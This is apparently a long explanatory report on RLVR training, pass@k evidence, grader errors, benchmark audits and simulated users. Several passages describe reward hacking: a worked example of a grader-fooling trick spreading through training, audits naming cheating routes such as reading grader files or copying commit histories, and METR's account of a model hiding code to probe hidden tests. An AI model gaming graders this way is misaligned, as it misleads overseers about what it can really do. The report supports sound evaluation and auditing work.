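ProRL had the largest gain with one attempt, but its prolonged training did not prevent a loss at 128 attempts. The losses are real but small. Neither 7-billion-parameter model clearly had one, though both could still fall behind their base models with more attempts. Yang trained a small Qwen model with four versions of GRPO and allowed up to 4,096 attempts. All four trained models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

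### How a model loses a problem it could solve

Yang's data include a case much like the invented example above. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

After training, the success rate rose on most of the hard problems, those that a base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, typically between twofold and sevenfold. On a minority of them, it fell to zero. These lost problems made up 2–3% of the problems the base models could solve, and they accounted for the whole deficit at high k. The trained models almost always finished their answers to these problems, but kept giving the same wrong one, which was often the base model's most common mistake. In most cases they failed even when Yang gave them the beginning of a correct solution.

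Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces such losses to solutions that seldom appear in a group of rollouts. When no rollout for a problem succeeds, GRPO has no success to reinforce there, but updates from other problems keep changing the model and can remove the rare solution. Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems where the base model has shown little evidence of success. Across three training seeds, it outperformed ordinary GRPO with both one attempt and many attempts per problem, so the loss seems avoidable.

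Training can also enable a model to solve problems it could not solve before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. A larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the average did not show this gain. But luck may explain some of the newly solved problems. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in 500, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training.

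### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random has about a 12% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts. A large k can therefore reward guessing, and the base model may guess more widely than the trained one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tries to exclude guesses by counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. It reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its ordinary pass@k, while the trained version's reasoning was usually correct. However, an 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, and a model that small can miss errors or reject sound arguments.

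Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions themselves. Of the hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution, as did five of six on AIME. The trained model's figures were similar, at 23 of 25 and four of six. Guessing doesn't explain much of the base model's coverage in these samples, though they are small. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the crossings in coding, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

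### Combining known skills

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from an experiment with invented functions. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform a string of letters, for instance by reversing or repeating it. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't have memorised them in pre-training. After the model had learned them, Yuan and colleagues hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train it to predict the output of one function applied to the result of another.

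Practice on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training included some two-function problems, the model learned to combine functions and went on to solve problems with more functions than it had seen in training. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, provided the model already knew the puzzle's basic steps.

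In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), the pass@k results depended on task difficulty. According to a summary of the experiment, the base model caught up with the trained model on single functions as k increased, as it did for Yue and colleagues. With three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead even at high k. Yuan and colleagues infer that the pessimistic findings apply only to tasks where the base model already does well within a moderate number of attempts.

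Later studies agree about single skills but disagree about what the model must know beforehand. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning helped only if the earlier supervised training had included two-problem chains. The starting difficulty may explain why this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout fails, and a model that has never seen a chain may sometimes solve a chain of two problems but almost never a chain of five.

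*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports more uneven generalisation on Countdown. The model learned to handle more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of operations, but remained weak on one arrangement.

The effect also appears with ordinary mathematics problems and somewhat larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into pairs for training and tested the models on chains of three:

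| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are average success rates per attempt, so the models trained on single problems might still have caught up if given many attempts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills was often not enough for the combined tasks. A customer-service environment that trains a model to look up orders and issue refunds as separate tasks may therefore fail to teach it to find the right order and then refund it.

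### Scores that rise on random rewards

A before-and-after comparison can also show a gain when the model has learned nothing from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. In their original abstract, they reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format of the answer.

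Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance. Under a typical setting, the rule stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing it down once it has fallen by 20%. A token that starts at 90% can't rise by 20%, so the rule only limits how far it can fall. Behaviour that is already common therefore tends to become more common. Qwen reasoned by writing out computer code, without running it, in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% after. Llama and OLMo, an openly documented model family, tend to reason in other ways, and random rewards often failed to help them.

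Another explanation is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to test questions in the models' training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence on faulty rewards, recounts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions from only the first 60% of each, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama could complete 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the effect to shortcuts based on memorised material.

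Memorisation and clipping may both contribute, since training could make a model more likely to recall an answer it has seen. But some researchers dispute both explanations. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rival account in which the clipping effect is too small to matter and strong models outside the Qwen family also improve. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training on random rewards mainly changed the entropy (spread) of the model's outputs. That paper argues that its training data is uncontaminated, which is a useful check but doesn't rule out memorised test questions.

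*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect of random rewards depends on a model's earlier training. OLMo-2 models from different stages of that training responded differently even to identical rollouts and rewards. The paper also tested random tokens in place of the training questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens, and the same was true of a Qwen and a Llama model. The instruction alone can apparently bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

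Many of the synthetic-environment experiments also used Qwen models, so a run with random rewards in the same environment would be a useful control. This doubt applies less to *PhantomEnvironments*, because the people in it are invented and its Llama and Phi models also improved.

### Low starting scores and statistical noise

A gain also looks larger if the reported starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with the developers' official figures and with standardised evaluations, and found discrepancies. According to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper by Shao and colleagues, that paper's starting score was 49.4% but should perhaps have been 64.3%. With the higher starting score, and if the scores after training are right, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to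 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. Correct rewards would then have produced more than twice the gain of random ones. The difference of about 15 points between the two starting scores is also close to what Shao and colleagues gained by rewarding the answer format alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to present answers in a way the grader could read.

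Settings other than the prompt can also shift a score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated published models under uniform conditions and warns that scores vary with the random seed and sampling settings. Small tests make this worse. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model answers half of them correctly in a single run, the standard error of its score is about 9 points. The difference between two such models has a margin of error of about 25 points either way if their results are independent. On MATH-500, that margin is about 6 points.

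Averaging many attempts at the same 30 problems reduces the part of this error that comes from sampling, but not the part that comes from having only 30 problems. For one comparison of pass@k curves, Yang calculated that with a budget of about a million attempts, 4,000 problems would give an 88% chance of detecting a real loss, while 1,000 problems with four times as many attempts each would give a 49% chance. Two training runs of the same recipe can also produce different models, and a developer can measure that variation only by training again, not by adding problems or attempts.

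### Beyond Qwen and beyond mathematics

The evidence for crossing curves still comes mainly from Qwen models. Every statistically supported crossing that Yang found involved a model built on Qwen. Llama's curves visibly crossed, but with too little statistical support to rule out chance. In coding, Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones, while Yang found no statistically supported crossing for two models trained mainly on mathematics. When Yang cut the token limit for coding to 2,000, both trained models scored below their base model at every k because they hit the limit even more often than it did.

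*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool-using agent trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model even when both had many attempts. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, trained with GRPO on 200 questions that it could answer with a search tool. On 100 test questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the base model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model never did, and missed one that the base model had solved.

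Zhai and colleagues present this as proof that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do. Six changed questions are weak evidence for that, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three. With a single attempt, it scored slightly lower than the base model on the search questions (33.5% compared with 36.3%). By their own analysis, training had mostly made the model choose more often among search strategies it already had.

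The evidence from their comparison with imitation is stronger. A third model, trained to imitate 200 model sessions built from the same questions, solved only 73 of the test questions. It missed nine that the model trained with reinforcement learning solved, and solved only one that the other model missed. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. The imitating model also tried fewer approaches, averaging about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Imitating DeepSeek-R1, however, had broadened the range of problems a model could solve, so the effect of imitation depends on the examples.

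None of these comparisons includes a frontier model, and the largest model tested has 32 billion parameters. The comparisons also require the version of a model from before reinforcement learning, which commercial developers seldom release.

### What greater reliability is worth

Whether the difference matters to a customer depends on how easily someone can check an attempt. For a coding task with good tests, a developer could run the base model 64 times and keep a version that passes. Training then mostly saves computing time, and if the trained model does worse at high k, the developer loses solutions that the base model would have found. When a model issues refunds, the company can't make several attempts and choose the correct one afterward, so a rise from 10% to 90% on the first attempt would turn a useless assistant into one that might be usable with supervision.

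In long tasks, improved reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of finishing without an error is less than one in a quadrillion, so we would not see it succeed in any realistic number of attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 99%, it finishes about 60% of the time without having learned any new steps. Measured by pass@k, the whole job would count as a new ability even though each step would count as an old one.

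The evidence so far supports claims of greater reliability more often than claims of new ability. A higher pass@1 on fresh problems than a properly tested base model achieves is enough to show that a model has become more reliable. To show a new ability, a developer would also have to show that the base model fails even when given a large, stated number of attempts. The experiments on combining skills come closest to showing this, but only for small, artificial tasks.

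## Audits of tasks, graders and test software

All of these comparisons rely on graders, which can accept wrong work or reject correct work. The tests for the leap-year task might pass a repair that also allows 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. They might also fail a correct repair if they call a helper function that the library's developers added but the instruction never mentions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives some common causes of these errors. Mathematics graders usually don't check the intermediate steps and sometimes misread a correct answer, and unit tests can cover only part of what a program does.

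Suppose a model really solves a share p of its tasks, and the grader accepts a share a of wrong attempts and rejects a share r of right ones. Then

reported score = a + p × (1 − r − a)

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones, a model that solves 60% of its tasks scores 52%. If training raises the true share to 80%, the score rises to 66%, so a real gain of 20 points is measured as 14. Constant error rates therefore make a gain look smaller than it is. The reported gain can exceed the real one only if training changes the error rates, because the model learns either to produce wrong solutions that the grader accepts or to avoid the kinds of correct solution that it rejects.

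Random errors also do limited harm to the training signal. As long as correct attempts pass more often than wrong ones, reinforcement learning pushes the model in the right direction, though more slowly. If two of eight rollouts repair the leap-year bug and the tests reject one of them, GRPO gives the rejected repair an advantage of −0.38, the same as each of the six failures. Over many groups, however, correct repairs still receive a higher average advantage than wrong ones.

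Consistent grading errors are worse than random ones. If the tests require a function name that isn't in the instructions, usually every rollout fails and the model learns nothing from the task. But if the model guesses the name in one rollout out of 64, GRPO strongly reinforces that guess.

### How a rare trick takes over

Consistent false acceptance is the most dangerous error because training searches for it. Suppose that a model attempts a task honestly in 99% of rollouts and succeeds in 30% of those. In the other 1% it uses a trick that the grader always accepts. As a simplification, let each round of training change the share of each strategy in proportion to its average reward, and assume that honest attempts don't improve:

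| Round | Rollouts that use the trick | Reported score | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 2% |

Before training, about one passing attempt in 31 is false, so an auditor who read 20 of them could easily miss the trick. After six rounds of training, 98% of passing attempts are false. If honest attempts improved as well, the trick would spread more slowly, but it would keep some advantage until honest attempts always succeeded. An audit of the grader on an untrained model's attempts is therefore a poor guide to the grader's error rate after training.

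*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately uses a flawed grader. In a small training task, a model translates digits with a rule table, and the grader checks only the last part of the answer. It accepts every correct answer, but it gives the same reward to a hack that gets only that part right. The experimenters also have the complete answers, so they can track reward and correctness separately during training. A developer who has only the grader sees the reward rise but can't tell whether correctness is rising too.

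Some faults are easier to find before training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three exploits that its researchers found in their draft reward. In a pilot run, they also found a fault that their exploit tests could not catch. One part of the reward was meant to check whether the model obeyed an instruction about which language to use, but the grader never received the instruction, so that part scored zero for every attempt without raising an error. Their training program now will not start if the instructions are missing from the data.

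### Two coding benchmarks

Much of the detailed auditing concerns benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests like those in the leap-year example. Three software experts independently reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the set. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour the description didn't request, and another 5.1% had other serious flaws.

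One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The problem description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. If nobody could honestly solve those 82 and all the others were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress. The faulty tests can also reward contamination, because a model could pass some of the flawed problems by remembering the original fix from its training data.

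Auditing the problems a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it tends to miss tests that accept incorrect ones. If a weak test suite passes every plausible attempt, the model appears to solve the problem, so the problem is never sampled. To find these weak tests, an auditor would have to examine problems the model appears to have solved.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter screened every task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Software agents investigated each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision, and five engineers separately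 reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true figure could be higher because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

This audit also found tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents and researcher in 4.1%. Setting those tasks aside leaves about 23% to 25% of the benchmark with faults that tend to make correct work fail. If nobody could honestly pass those tasks, the highest honest score would be 75% to 77%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. Either some of them can be passed honestly despite their faults, or the model passed some by guessing, remembering or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test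 is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### Errors in FrontierMath

Mathematics problems can contain errors even when each has a single final answer that a program can check. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard original problems of this kind, written and reviewed by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, which runs it, had a random sample of the problems reviewed a second time and found that about one in 20 needed correction.

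In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a thorough human review, Epoch AI released a new version in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

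The final count is about eight times the estimate from the earlier sample. A second expert may miss the same subtle mistake as the first, particularly in a problem that takes days to solve. AI systems are now useful for auditing such material, and OpenAI says they are useful for auditing code too.

A wrong entry in the answer key makes the grader fail a model that finds the true answer and pass one that repeats the author's mistake. The published counts don't separate wrong answers from badly worded questions, so readers can't tell from them how much any model's old score should change. Computer-checked proofs remove some of this uncertainty. For a later set of 68 conjectures, Epoch AI uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. A proof that passes is reliable only if the conjecture was translated into Lean correctly, and an AI system translated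 18 of the 68.

### Agent benchmarks and training environments

Audits of tasks in which a model acts over many steps have found similar faults. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reviews several of these audits. One project set AI agents to attack, repair and solve 1,968 command-line tasks and found that the attackers could cheat on 323, about one in six. Another, BenchJack, found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks. A third, ABA, flagged more than a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks. These figures aren't comparable, because each project defines a flaw differently. A task that allows cheating may still measure ability well if the tested model doesn't cheat.

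The audits of SWE-bench, FrontierMath and agent benchmarks cover test sets, so they don't give an error rate for the environments that laboratories buy for training, most of which are private. But there are reasons to expect similar faults in those environments. SWE-rebench's automatic check confirms only that the tests accept the original developers' fix. Language models often write the tests for other collections, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a finding that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted the correct repairs and rejected the incorrect ones.

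*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examines training data in which tests supplied the reward. It publishes each correction as a new test that its researchers have run. Reviews of Agent World Model's environments, which are also training material, found bugs in most of them, although language models carried out those reviews.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a developer auditing 147 training environments during training. Every one to three days, the developer extracted a record of each session, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions per round. The developer checked for signs of broken software, such as sessions that crashed or returned more than one final result, and for signs of cheating: reading the grader's files, using version-control commands to look past the task's starting point, or downloading from sites that host code.

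The developers also looked at the distribution of scores, because when many sessions receive exactly the same score, some fixed answer usually earns it without any work. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work from the editing history and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding in the original logs before changing anything.

Repeating the audit addresses the weakness in the worked example, since a trick too rare to notice in round 0 would be common by round 4. Reading the highest-scoring attempts also makes sense, because successful cheating produces high scores. But the automatic searches find only known kinds of cheating, and a trick that gets a moderate score could spread without appearing among the top three sessions.

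### How scoring rules change a result

Auditors who agree about what a model did must still decide how to count it. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

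METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
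|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting the cheating attempts as successes measures how well the model satisfies the grader by any means. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Yet the true figure could be below even 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

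METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had supplied some of those results and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

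A harness can change a model's score substantially even when the grading is not in dispute. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, had a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model takes only the notes it chooses to write from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Some of the results were:

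| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A model using the adapter with extended reasoning turned off scored 34 points higher than the same model at maximum reasoning effort without the adapter. The Standard harness tests models from different developers under the same conditions, so their scores can be compared. Scores with the adapter better indicate the performance a customer could get by using OpenAI's features. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

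Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the company's scores. A developer who changes the harness between the tests before and after training could therefore report a large improvement even if the model had not changed.

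### Training on checked and unchecked websites

Finding faults in an environment doesn't show how much they matter for training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect by training the same kind of model on generated websites with and without repairs.

A language model generated 500 websites for shopping, banking, health care and three other fields. The pages looked plausible, but only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. One task asked for a wireless mouse costing less than $30. The product list gave the price as $24.99, but the product page gave it as $34.99. The shopping cart page was missing, and the "Add to cart" button didn't add anything to the cart. The grader checked for an order marked "placed", but no button on the site could create one, so every attempt failed regardless of the model's ability.

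To check a site, Zhang and colleagues first convert it into a structured description of its pages, links, database records, tasks and the buttons that change stored data. Ordinary code finds dead links and invalid records. Four GPT-4 agents then look for missing page elements, implausible content, impossible tasks and contradictions between pages. The system repairs faults in an order based on which ones cause others, and rechecks the affected parts. It stops when no critical fault remains and every task has a known sequence of actions that satisfies the grader. This takes about 18 minutes per site.

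The repairs raised the share of possible tasks to 94.8%. Because the repair process uses the same kind of search as this measurement, Zhang and colleagues also built a separate search program and replayed a sample of tasks themselves. These two checks gave 92.9% and 91.7%. Simple checks by ordinary code alone raised the share only to 53.2%, and people's success rate on the sites fell from 36.9% to 27.2%.

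Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train small policies that choose among the clickable elements on a page. They tested them on a subset of WebArena, on WebShop, and on MiniWoB++, a collection of short browser exercises. The success rates, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Training | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
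| Checked sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Checked sites, reward also for progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The full method did better on all three tests, but part of its advantage comes from the extra rewards for progress, such as putting the right product in the cart. Zhang and colleagues don't say which reward they used on the unchecked sites. If it was the reward for finishing, checking alone added 2.3 points on WebArena, which is within the margin of error, and 7.6 and 9.6 points on the other two tests.

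Two further experiments better isolate the effect of the checks. With the progress rewards still in place, removing the agent that looks for impossible tasks cut success on new synthetic sites from 58.7% to 38.5%. Zhang and colleagues also put one kind of fault at a time back into repaired sites and retrained. Missing buttons and unreachable pages did the most damage, although strange text and malformed dates were more common. A count of bugs is therefore a poor measure of an environment's quality. This may be why Agent World Model's buggy environments still produced gains, since their bugs blocked few of the tasks.

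These results may not carry over to language models. The policies have fewer than 10 million parameters, while the smallest language models in the transfer experiments have about 300 times as many. The policies also learned with PPO, in which attempts at an impossible task can still change the policy in misleading ways, whereas with GRPO such a task would only waste computing time. Because the main fault here was impossible tasks, the experiment gives little evidence about the opposite error, where the grader accepts wrong work and a larger model learns to exploit this.

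### Tests built like the training tasks

Even an error-free grader can overstate a gain if the benchmark has the same form as the training tasks. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and training collections such as SWE-rebench all build tasks from past code changes and grade solutions with the project's own tests. Training on such tasks can teach a model what hidden tests of this kind usually require, such as the function names that maintainers tend to choose, so fewer of its correct solutions would fail. Its score would then rise on any benchmark built the same way, but that part of the improvement would not help a customer who has no hidden tests.

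Developers' hiring may make training environments more similar to benchmarks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best people to build these environments are probably those who create benchmarks that others use. However, one founder said that some coding environments are moving away from the SWE-bench format towards fuller copies of a programmer's working tools.

As a precaution, developers often keep some material out of training, but how much this helps depends on what they hold out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* combines 16 rule tables with 64 inputs and ensures that no combination appears in both training and testing, but the same table can appear in both. Success on the test combinations would show that the model hadn't merely memorised answers, but not that it could use a new table. Zhang and colleagues hold out entire websites whose page templates and task conditions don't occur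 in training. This test is stricter, but the same system generates both sets of sites, with the same kinds of button and grader.

Their outside tests fit the suspicion that the gains depend partly on the form of the tasks. The gains were largest on WebShop and MiniWoB++, which they say share more structure with the training sites, and smallest on WebArena. But the tests also differ in difficulty, so three of them aren't enough to show that form explains the pattern. In a more direct experiment, a second team with no knowledge of the training tasks would write new instructions and graders for the same underlying jobs. Any drop in the trained model's advantage on the new version would measure how much of the gain depended on form.

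Secrecy has the narrower benefit of helping to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI holds back. If an OpenAI model did much better on the problems OpenAI can see than on the other 50, that would suggest it had trained on the ones OpenAI can see. But a score near 50% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only a large difference would be informative. Keeping most of FrontierMath private also did not prevent errors in 42% of it, and it left outside mathematicians with few problems to check.

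Held-out environments also become less reliable with reuse. If a developer tests every new version on the same ones and keeps the best, some of the winning score will be luck, just as the best of ten equally good strategies in a flawed simulator will look better than it is. Fresh tasks would remove that bias, but if the same team writes them and uses the same grader, the grader will still accept the kinds of faulty work it accepted before.

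## Paired tests that replace a simulated part with the real one

A paired test measures how much the faults in a simulated part, such as a grader or a customer, change a model's score, which an audit of that part doesn't show. The researcher keeps the model and the tasks the same, replaces one simulated part with the real one, and compares the two scores. The difference is that part's contribution to the sim-to-real gap, and task difficulty can't explain it because the tasks are the same. The new score still doesn't come from real use, because the other parts remain simulated. In a test where people replace a shop's simulated customers, for example, these parts include the shop, its orders and the grader.

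### People in place of simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on the 165 tasks of τ-bench. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier or changing a flight, and the grader checks the final state of the company's database.

A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the same customers from the same instructions. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Zhou and colleagues also had 31 language models play the customers, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

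The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated them, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient one. That 14-point gap is the largest among many simulators, so it overstates the typical gap and is probably partly due to chance.

The simulated customers were easier to serve partly because they wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o, by the share of the customer's messages that had each feature:

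| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Politeness, such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", the lookup failed, and the agent had to ask again. Later the customer wasn't sure which order the request was about, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the details in full sentences, confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. People also complained more when something went wrong, while simulated customers tended to suggest another way forward. An agent trained only with such simulated customers gets little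 practice handling missing information or impatience.

### How closely a simulator resembles people

Zhou and colleagues combine these comparisons into a likeness index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they divide twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two rates. Politeness rates of 15.3% and 49.0% give 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 48 out of 100. The index averages four behaviour scores with two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

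A higher index doesn't guarantee a more accurate success rate. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and GPT-4o 71.2, but when Zhou and colleagues compared success rates among tasks of similar difficulty, the rates were off by an average of 17 points with GPT-5.1 as the customer and about 10 with GPT-4o. Rates from different groups of people differed by about 8 points, so despite its excessive politeness, GPT-4o was almost as good as a second group of people for estimating success rates.

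Telling a simulator to act more like a person can make its results less accurate. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the average error in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

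Models trained specifically to imitate users did not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues tested four, and the agent did worse with each of them than with people. One of the four, UserLM-8B, comes from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which also found that assistants did worse with the simulator and attributes this to greater realism. Zhou and colleagues instead think these simulators are bad at following complicated role-play instructions. Their results support that explanation for τ-bench, because UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

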